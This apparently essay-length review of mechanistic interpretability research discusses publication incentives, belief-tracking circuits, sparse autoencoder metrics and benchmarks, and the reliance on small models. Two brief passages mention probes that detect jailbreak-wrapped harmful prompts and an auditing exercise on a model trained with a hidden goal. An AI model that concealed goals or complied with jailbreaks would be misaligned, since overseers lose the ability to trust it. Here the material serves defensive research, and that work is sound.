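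Academic careers are also a poor explanation for how the shift began. The induction heads paper came from Anthropic and the IOI paper mostly from Redwood Research. Another of the circuits that Conmy and colleagues used, for completing Python documentation, first appeared on the Alignment Forum. The ACDC team included Conmy, who was independent, and people from University College London, the University of Cambridge and the safety organisation FAR AI. They did part of the work at Redwood. Their stated aim was to make circuit research possible on larger models, and people worried about advanced AI would probably want that whether or not they needed papers.

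Publication incentives more plausibly explain the many variants that followed, since reviewers can easily compare speed and faithfulness scores. But people who only wanted a better tool would have written some of the same papers.

### What the counts of papers can show

If new methods have displaced case studies, case studies should make up a falling share of papers. No published count measures that share. The closest is Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of explainability papers, which gives an overall figure of 77% for new methods. That figure is an average over six conferences, shown here in date order.

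| Conference | New method is the main contribution | Mainly about mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | 76% | 8% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 75% | 18% |
| ICLR 2024 | 75% | 20% |
| ICML 2024 | 75% | 17% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 80% | 23% |
| ICLR 2025 | 80% | 30% |

The share of papers proposing new methods was already 76% when mechanistic researchers began arriving in large numbers, and it rose only to 80% while their share of the papers nearly quadrupled. That is little displacement, though it is hard to know what was normal without figures from before 2023. At ACL in 2025, 27% of the explainability papers were mechanistic, and a lower share, 66%, proposed new methods.

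Moshkovitz and colleagues do not report how many of the mechanistic papers proposed methods. In the table, 30% of ICLR 2025 papers were mechanistic and 20% did not propose a method. Even if that 20% were all mechanistic, another 10% of the papers were mechanistic and did propose a method. So the share of mechanistic papers there that proposed methods could be anywhere from a third to all of them.

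The survey's categories don't fit case studies well either. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide whether each paper mainly proposed a new method or mainly analysed existing ones. The IOI paper fits neither category because it mainly studies GPT-2 small. It also introduced path patching, so Gemini could have put it in either. The researchers checked 25 of Gemini's answers across all their questions and agreed with 88% of them. This suggests that Gemini usually read the papers correctly, but it doesn't solve the problem of papers that fit neither category.

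Other reviews do not fill the gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) records the architecture, technique, available code and model size for each work it reviews, but not whether the work's main contribution was a method or a finding. Barez and colleagues arrange much of their survey by method. Finding the papers is also difficult. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes a search of the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" that returned just 24 results.

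The claim that methods have crowded out case studies therefore rests on testimony and examples. Khanbayov and Kurban counted nearly eight times as many mechanistic papers in 2025 as in 2023, so case studies could have grown in number even if their share of the field shrank.

### A recent case study: how a model tracks beliefs

Some academics still write long case studies. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) investigated how a model tracks what the characters in a story believe. The team included David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small.

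The researchers wrote simple stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model answered correctly.

Prakash and colleagues hypothesized that the model numbers things by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink. At the word "beer", the model stores the numbers of its character and object. To answer a question, the model looks back for the drink whose stored numbers match, retrieves that drink's own number ("second drink"), and then looks back again to fetch the word. They call each of these steps a lookback.

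One test used a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied activations from the last token of the second story's prompt into the same place in the original story's prompt, one layer at a time. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the model had already retrieved the word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The lookback hypothesis predicts this result, because at those layers the second story's activations carry only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

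Other experiments traced the earlier steps. Patching the drink words made the model answer with the other drink, most strongly between layers 33 and 38. This fits the idea that each drink word stores the numbers of its owner and container.

The researchers then added a sentence stating that one character could see the other. When they copied this sentence's activations from a story where the character could see into one where the character could not, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Copying the question and answer activations instead worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. Prakash and colleagues infer that the model matches two copies of the same information at these intermediate layers, so changing only one copy breaks the match. They could not establish exactly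 what information the match retrieves, because their stories had only two characters.

They found supporting results in two other models, one with 405 billion parameters, and on a set of stories written by others. The stories are still very simple, and the analysis covers only cases the model got right. But its explanation of a mechanism is at least as ambitious as the IOI study's, and it develops Wang and colleagues' observation that some heads in GPT-2 small pass on the position of a name instead of the name itself.

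Another exception is an earlier paper by Prakash, Bau and others on how models keep track of objects. It has "A Case Study" in its title, and ICLR accepted it in 2024. But Bau's laboratory is well known, and the belief study had support from the US National Science Foundation, Google and Open Philanthropy, among others. A student in a less secure group might reasonably decide against a long study of a single mechanism.

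Bau does think this kind of work needs defending. In a NeurIPS workshop talk, published as *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), he urged researchers to keep doing "good long-term science" on questions such as what it means to think. He was answering Neel Nanda's call for a more "pragmatic" kind of interpretability, not complaining about reviewers or method papers.

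## Have benchmarks distorted the research or disciplined it?

Nanda's call for pragmatic interpretability grew partly out of disappointment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). His team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on them and concluded in December 2025 that it had been judging its progress by the wrong metrics. Much of the field had used the same metrics, so SAEs are the best test of whether metrics misdirected interpretability research.

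### Two scores and the curve between them

Nobody knows which features a language model really uses, so nobody can check an SAE's dictionary against the right answer. Researchers measured two other things instead. Reconstruction error is how far the SAE's version of an activation vector is from the original. Sparsity is the average number of dictionary entries active at once, usually written L0. Training minimises a combination of the two:

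‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

Here x is the activation vector, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and the researcher chooses λ. Raising λ reduces the number of active entries but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Training several SAEs with different values of λ produces a curve of error against L0. A new design counts as better if its curve is lower, meaning less error for the same number of active entries.

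Papers also report how much the reconstruction harms the model's predictions. If H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* its loss when the SAE's output replaces the activations, and H₀ its loss when zeros replace them, then

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

For example, if these losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 11.0, the SAE recovers 97.5%.

Both scores are reasonable up to a point. An SAE that reconstructs badly has missed something, and one that needs thousands of active entries explains little. But *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with an infinitely large dictionary could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active entry at a time. It would have an entry for every possible activation, which would tell a researcher nothing.

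A milder version of this problem occurs in real SAEs. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for "mammal" and another for "pig", so text about a pig activates both. If the SAE instead learns "pig" and "mammal other than a pig", it can reconstruct the activations just as well with only one active entry. Its score improves, but anyone who uses the mammal entry to find mammals will miss the pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an entry for words starting with S that works on 95% of them and inexplicably fails on the rest.

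### The race for a better curve

New SAE designs appeared quickly after Anthropic's study in late 2023, and Karvonen and colleagues list ten from 2024 alone. Some changed how the SAE chooses its active entries. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the others to zero, while JumpReLU removes any coefficient below a learned threshold. Others changed the structure of the network or the quantity that training minimises. Most aimed to improve the curve, which the papers usually presented as their main evidence. Results on whether people could understand the features were often inconclusive.

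This looks a lot like the pattern critics attribute to academic publishing, in which many new methods each make a small gain on a shared score. But several of the main designs came from outside universities. OpenAI researchers introduced TopK and Google DeepMind researchers introduced JumpReLU. Two later designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, started as posts on the Alignment Forum.

In its retrospective, the DeepMind team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" and would have learned much faster by testing SAEs on useful tasks. It had taken up SAEs in the hope of making any activation interpretable, but six months after Anthropic's study it knew little more about whether that was possible. It had found designs with lower error, but it did not know what a lower error meant if it was still well above zero, or how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

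These were salaried employees who did not need papers to finish a degree, which weakens a purely academic explanation. A simpler explanation is that the curve was quick to compute and showed clearly whether a change had helped, when little else did. Publication may still have played some part. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's team named scaling SAEs and studying their basic science as its two main goals, and described the update's results as below its "bar for a paper". Company researchers can also want papers for their standing in the field. But if people with secure jobs and plenty of computing power made the same mistake, removing the pressure on students would probably not have prevented it.

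### Testing SAEs on useful tasks

The team had begun to correct itself before the retrospective. Earlier in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to use SAEs to detect when a user asks a chat model for something harmful, a task that people outside interpretability care about. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some wrapped in jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply), and tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

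They expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation vector, so it might learn accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few SAE entries should have to rely on the important concepts. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing at random gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

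The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE entry could not fit the training data. With about 20 entries, SAE probes did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, contrary to the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The SAE's reconstruction had also lost relevant information, since a linear probe trained on it lost only 0.002 AUROC on familiar prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

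SAEs did help in one way: the team used them to find that only the harmless training prompts included questions, so a probe could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team fixed the data, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison is a little unfair to SAEs. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that even an ideal SAE should win this test, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few features. They still gave SAE research a lower priority and advised others to spend less effort on improving the curve.

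They posted these results as informal notes because they did not think the material would make a good paper. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), a more systematic study with a similar message, was published at ICML. It tested SAE probes on a wide range of classification problems. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

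*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes an experiment on 113 datasets. For each dataset, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary methods. They then added SAE probes to the list, chose again, and checked whether the test score improved. They tried this with as few as two training examples, with unbalanced classes, with wrong labels, and with test data from a different source. SAE probes gave no advantage in any of these conditions.

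Some SAE results looked good until the researchers strengthened the baseline. When they let SAE probes combine information from all the tokens in a text, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when they gave an ordinary probe the same ability. They also found that newer SAE designs were not significantly better than older ones, even though the newer designs had better curves. This is the most direct evidence against the 2024 race to improve SAE designs.

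A reader objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse than an ordinary probe. If the property depends on dozens of features, a probe limited to 16 entries will miss most of them, while an ordinary probe can combine many weak signals. That is a good reason not to dismiss SAEs altogether, but it doesn't explain why a year of better curves made so little difference.

The preprint of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* called it surprising how few negative results existed on practical uses of SAEs. Researchers may have found such results and left them unpublished, or they may not have looked. ICML did accept this paper's negative results.

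### A broader benchmark, and an audit of it

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to replace the curve with something better. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics, including how well a single entry detects a labelled concept and how much absorption occurs. Another metric, RAVEL, tests whether changing a few entries can switch a model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

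SAEs that did well on the curve did not reliably do well on other metrics. The clearest case was the Matryoshka design, which trains smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, so that general concepts such as "mammal" are more likely to keep their own entries. Matryoshka SAEs did worse than TopK and BatchTopK on the curve, but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity.

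A broader benchmark seemed to correct a mistake that a narrow one had encouraged, but a later audit makes this less certain. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had helped build SAEBench, checked six of its evaluations, including one added after SAEBench was published.

Two metrics did especially badly. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one that has seen only male doctors, and measures how well deleting the SAE entries for gender removes the bias. Chanin generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features to construct a perfect SAE, and the metric ranked it below 11 of 35 trained ones. The other, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether deleting the entries for one class, such as a profession, leaves the other classes unaffected. At some settings, its scores fell during training, as if an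 untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends dropping both metrics. They are two of the five on which Matryoshka came out best, so only the other three now support its advantage.

The remaining metrics were more sensible but often too noisy for close comparisons. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Researchers may have stuck with the curve for so long partly because it can detect small improvements that metrics closer to what they care about often miss. That precision helps someone writing a paper about a small change, as well as anyone trying to find out whether the change worked.

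### When prompting is allowed to compete

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also compares them with prompting and fine-tuning, the ordinary ways of controlling a language model. The group, mostly from Stanford University, took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE features for two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text and steer the model to include it in an answer.

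For steering, the model answered general instructions, and another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any rating is zero. An answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the question therefore gets nothing. The table gives averages over two layers in each of the two models.

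| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the paper's new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, entry chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
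| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference-in-means method just subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. It beat SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering. Even a simple word count detected concepts far better than an SAE entry chosen by its label. Using labelled examples to choose the entry improved detection but not steering.

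Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the result. A language model wrote the labels, which often described particular words and missed more abstract ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also objects that the benchmark's concepts, taken from SAE features, are often very narrow, and that its test prompts were not designed to suit them. But choosing concepts from an SAE's own list should have helped the SAE.

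Some later work partly defends SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by a different method, looking for those that were active on posts that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had tagged with a particular topic. With these labels, steering with SAEs roughly matched AxBench's published score for LoRA on several topics, though it was still worse than prompting. They also found cases where the language model judge gave a concept rating of zero to an answer that clearly fitted the topic.

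This shows that some SAE entries steer well and that the old labels made them hard to find. The test was easier than AxBench, however, because Jørgensen and Hansen removed entries that seemed unlikely to steer well and then kept only the 50 best matches between entries and tags. The LoRA score they matched may also be low. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on the smaller Gemma model, where Wu and colleagues had found about 0.64. The two set-ups differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a baseline that varies this much is a weak standard for success. The prompting score has been steadier. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) obtained 1.079 on the larger model, almost the same as the original.

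Researchers have also continued to improve the steering methods. Several members of the AxBench team presented a better one at NeurIPS 2025, and *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used AxBench's scoring to test a method based on sparse features. The method scored highest in five of six categories, though in one of them it led by only 1.399 to 1.389. New benchmarks have appeared too. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests steering across languages, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) evaluates steering methods on several dimensions. Researchers can also publish new benchmarks, so some of this activity may follow the same incentives as the earlier run of new designs.

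The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced by Aaron Mueller and others in 2025, tests something closer to the field's original aim. One part measures how well methods find the circuit behind a behaviour, and the other measures how well they find where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the digit it carries in an addition. According to *CLaS-Bench*, the best methods for these tasks were attribution methods (such as edge attribution patching) and distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn where the intermediate result is. Both did better than SAE features. Losing to these methods is a more serious problem for SAEs than losing to prompting, because they are also interpretability methods, whereas a prompt can't reveal a circuit.

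### What should an interpretability method have to beat?

Orgad and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have been "grading on a curve" by comparing their methods only with each other. They want researchers to ask, for instance, whether steering with an SAE makes a model refuse harmful requests more reliably than a well-written prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning would. In AxBench's steering tests, prompting scored nearly four times as high as difference in means, which scored well over twice as high as a linear probe. If Wu and colleagues had tested only difference in means, SAEs and linear probes, difference in means would have looked like an excellent steering method.

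A 2026 blog essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that such comparisons have a drawback. It distinguishes between learning how a model works and improving a chosen number, such as how often the model deceives people. Methods that look inside a model take more work than prompting, but the pragmatic approach still requires them to outperform it. The essay predicts that researchers will continue the projects that do well in these comparisons and drop the others, whether or not the projects taught anyone something about the model.

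Its main example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which use a language model to translate activations into English. Anthropic acknowledged that the translator could describe things the activations do not contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced which part of a description. The essay concludes that the method doesn't really explain the model and may not be safe to rely on. This is a fair criticism of the method but weak evidence for the trap. The essay doesn't identify any promising research abandoned because it lost to a baseline. SAEs are the obvious candidate, but the DeepMind team says it learned more about them from the comparisons than from the curve.

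The prediction also depends on which tasks researchers choose. The DeepMind team argues that a task can test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to discover it. They could use prompting for this too, but no method could succeed without finding out something true about the model. The team still thinks SAEs are useful for this kind of open-ended discovery. SAEBench, AxBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark mostly don't test it, because the researchers running them already know which concept or mechanism they are looking for. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* suggests that SAEs might do better on a benchmark that required a lot of interpretability work in a short time, since existing tools make SAE features quick to inspect.

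Leo Gao, who led the work on TopK at OpenAI, thinks the field needs stricter metrics that measure understanding directly. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he describes two. The first tests explanations of features. A researcher writes an explanation of when each feature is active, uses the explanations to simulate the activations, and substitutes the simulated values into the model. If the explanations are right, the model should work as well as before. The second, called causal scrubbing, tests explanations of circuits. A researcher replaces everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks that the model's behaviour stays the same.

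According to Gao, every technique currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker tests and make progress by moving to slightly stronger ones. He says this creates an incentive problem, because a circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older circuit that passed an easier one, and nobody wants to write that paper. To fix this, he thinks the field should value rigour much more highly.

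His own team's work illustrates the difficulty. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has more than 1,600 channels (26 attention heads with 64 channels each). Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and used a slightly stricter test of faithfulness. But it trained new models to be easier to interpret, so the comparison with GPT-2 is not direct. A reader who sees only another small circuit in another small model could easily miss the improvement.

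One commenter doubted that full understanding is possible, because real models contain too much detail for a person to grasp and other components often take over when a researcher removes one. If so, the strictest scores may stay at zero however much researchers value rigour. Gao also gives no example of a paper that someone decided not to write. The SAE race fits his account in one respect, since researchers competed on a score that could show small gains. But the DeepMind team, which also competed on such a score, says it chose a poor measure of progress and doesn't mention reviewers.

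## Why is so much of the work done on small models?

The IOI circuit and the newer circuits from Leo Gao's team come from models far smaller than those people use every day. Publication deadlines may be part of the reason. But Gao works at OpenAI, which has plenty of computing power, and he defends small models on scientific grounds.

### Which models do researchers study?

The best published figure comes from *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), in which Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues looked at 184 papers from a survey of interpretability research. For each paper, they recorded how the largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) scored on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing would score about 25%. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%, although researchers could have downloaded much better ones.

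The figure measures the models' capability, not their size. Newer small models do better on such tests, so repeating the survey could show an improvement even if nobody had moved to a larger model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also build software for studying large models, which gives them a reason to stress the gap.

Some later papers use models with a few billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. *MIB* (2025), which introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests four models, from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to a Llama model with 8 billion. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count the letters in words, uses models with 2 to 9 billion because they make the experiments "more manageable".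 By comparison, the largest Llama 3.1 model, which anyone can download, has 405 billion.

The tasks are small too. Orgad and colleagues say that many mechanistic studies look only at how a model predicts a single next token, whereas people use models to write long answers. The IOI task is an example, though nobody seems to have counted how many studies do this. A single token is convenient because it gives the researcher one position to examine and one score to explain. In a long answer, each token also becomes part of the input for the next.

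### A model small enough to explain completely

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The model had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and it learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly got the training pairs right but needed about 10,000 passes through the training data to answer the other pairs correctly, a delay that researchers call grokking.

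The model turns out to treat each number as an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The first step of the model converts the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and the MLP then combine these into the cosine and sine of the two angles added together:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

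Finally, for every possible answer c, the output weights compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This equals 1, its maximum, when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, though, some wrong answers come very close. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998. The model avoids this by adding the results for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, the right answer would get 5 and the answer off by 8 would get only about 1.4.

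Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this explanation. When they broke the model's input weights down into waves, only six frequencies had more than negligible strength, and the later parts of the model used five of them. The model computed its output from ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation along each direction. Most individual neurons also fitted a simple combination of sines and cosines at one frequency.

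They then removed the five frequencies from the model, which reduced it to guessing. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. When they replaced the model's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula did the task a little better than the original model.

The explanation also helped them understand grokking. They measured how well the model performed with only the five frequencies and how well it performed without them. Both measures changed gradually, well before the sudden improvement on unseen pairs. The model had first memorised the training pairs and then slowly built the circuit. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, removed what the model had memorised.

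With a small model trained on modular addition, researchers could test every possible input, write down the right answer to each, and retrain the model whenever they wanted. They could not do all of this with a large language model. *Grokking on modular addition*, a page of code for repeating the experiment, puts a full training run at about 21 minutes on one graphics processor, or three hours without one.

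### Do the findings carry over to larger models?

Even small models can solve the same problem in different ways. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers found that some networks learn modular addition with an algorithm they named "Pizza", rather than the original "Clock". But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a very different kind of network, which adds numbers shown as images.

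The IOI task has at least three known solutions. Sawant and Krejčí compare the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small with the mechanism in a 370-million-parameter Mamba model, which has no attention heads. The Mamba model shifts each name forward by one position and performs most of the important computation in its 39th layer. A transformer with one layer and two heads can also learn a simplified version of the task, with one head adding up evidence and the other suppressing wrong answers. The IOI circuit therefore describes GPT-2 small, not the task in general. Comparing these models does not isolate the effect of scale, however, because they also differ in design and training.

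Induction heads are a better test because researchers have looked for them in models of many sizes. Large models have them too, but Olsson and colleagues were less sure that they account for most in-context learning there. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) studied GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on prompts that demonstrate a task with a few examples, such as words followed by their plurals. Some of the heads with the largest effect on its answers did not behave like induction heads on repeated random text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* treats the two kinds of head as distinct mechanisms, but finds correlations between them. Someone who studied only the small attention-only models would be right that larger models have induction heads, but could easily miss the other heads.

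Researchers have also begun to study large models directly. The belief-tracking study by Prakash and colleagues, for instance, covered models with up to 405 billion parameters. In 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing circuits in its production models, which replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute and follows the connections between features. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method does not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that it gives clean circuits only for one prompt at a time. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao says the method gives up some rigour to work on the largest models.

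Another approach is to build models that are meant to be interpretable and check whether they stay that way as they grow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds a module of human-understandable concepts to a language model. The paper fits trends to small models trained with very different amounts of computing power, then uses those trends to predict the results for an 8-billion-parameter model. The predicted loss was within 0.11 nats of the actual loss. For the interpretability scores, the paper reports only that the predictions stayed within the scores' "natural ranges", which is a much weaker result.

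Methods have carried over to large models more clearly than findings have. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) considers it uncertain whether even the methods will work on the most advanced systems. Part of the difficulty is that researchers can't draw a random sample of models. As *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out, the available models exist because they suited some company or research project, and few come in several versions trained from different random starting points. The Pythia models are an exception, which helps explain why they appear in so many interpretability papers even though they are small and fairly old.

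### The scientific case for small models

Gao and colleagues wanted circuits that people could understand down to individual weights. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

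They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well with everything outside the circuit held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

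One task is to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. An early MLP layer produces two signals. One marks where the opening quote is, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal forward. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and individual channels) and 9 connections.

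A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a high average means one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The model did make these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation from a specially built small model can apply to other models, though only to ones of similar ability.

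Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers have had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They interpreted circuits by hand for only three of the 20 tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. They don't expect ever to build a frontier model this way, but they hope to build a series of understandable models up to the level of GPT-3, the 2020 language model, and look for the same patterns in larger models. They have also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early test, changing the quote signal in the sparse model made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other quotation mark.

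A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, makes a more radical case for small models in *AlgZoo* (2026). It released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, and it can't explain most of these networks. The ones it has studied longest take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

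| Length of sequence | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC think it understands the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Almost 100% | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

ARC's standard is unusually strict. An explanation must let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as they could estimate it by running the network on many examples. For the smallest network, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves like a linear formula. It then calculated that the network would fail on about one input in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

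This approach does not work for the 432-parameter network, which has too many regions to check one by one. ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number excluding certain positions. It also used the idea to design by hand a larger network that is 99% accurate. But it could not turn this partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

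Nanda and colleagues explained a modular addition model with more than 200,000 parameters, so size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to explain. Modular addition has a neat mathematical structure that the network copied, and their explanation didn't have to meet ARC's test. Still, if researchers can't fully explain a model with 432 parameters, they are unlikely to fully explain one with billions. ARC thinks that researchers who want complete explanations have spent too much time partially explaining very complex models and too little on slightly complex ones. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that the field studies models that are too small.

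### Cost, access and reviewers

Studying large models takes a lot of computing power and engineering work. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that a laboratory with top-end graphics processors can handle models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Larger models have to be split across several machines, and researchers have to adapt their code to match. Circuit research requires still more computation, because a larger model has more components to patch and each run takes longer. The available software also makes small models attractive. Sawant and Krejčí describe TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda first developed, as a way to test ideas quickly on models such as the GPT-2 family without much computing power.

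Secrecy explains less. Companies keep many leading models private, but that does not explain why someone would choose GPT-2 over the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

Reviewers have accepted work on small models. ICLR 2023 gave Nanda and colleagues' modular addition study an oral presentation and labelled it a "top 25%" paper. Other researchers have continued to study the task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), for example, describes how frequencies compete inside each neuron during training until one dominates. A student can be fairly confident that this kind of project is affordable and publishable. But the original study was unusually thorough, and its success doesn't show that reviewers prefer small models to large ones. Three of its five authors, including Nanda, were independent researchers at the time.

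If cost and access are the main obstacles, academics should move to larger models once someone else provides them. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built at Northeastern University, provides this access. Researchers write an experiment on their own computer, and the service runs it on a shared copy of a large model, such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama. NDIF lists 32 papers that have used its tools. This shows demand, but it is unclear from the total how many of those papers studied a model that the researchers could not have run themselves.

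More direct evidence comes from a European trial, *eDIF*, in which Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) gave 16 researchers free remote access to several models for about six weeks. The team chose them from 29 applicants, partly because they needed a lot of computing power. The participants still worked mostly with GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model, and used a 70-billion-parameter model only occasionally. They mainly asked for recent compact models to be added, though some also wanted larger ones.

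This result is evidence that access is not the only obstacle, but the trial was short and had technical problems. Downloading activations could take half an hour, and models spread over several processors sometimes crashed. People learning a new tool may also sensibly start with GPT-2. Heithoff and colleagues do not say how many experiments used each model, and few participants gave feedback.

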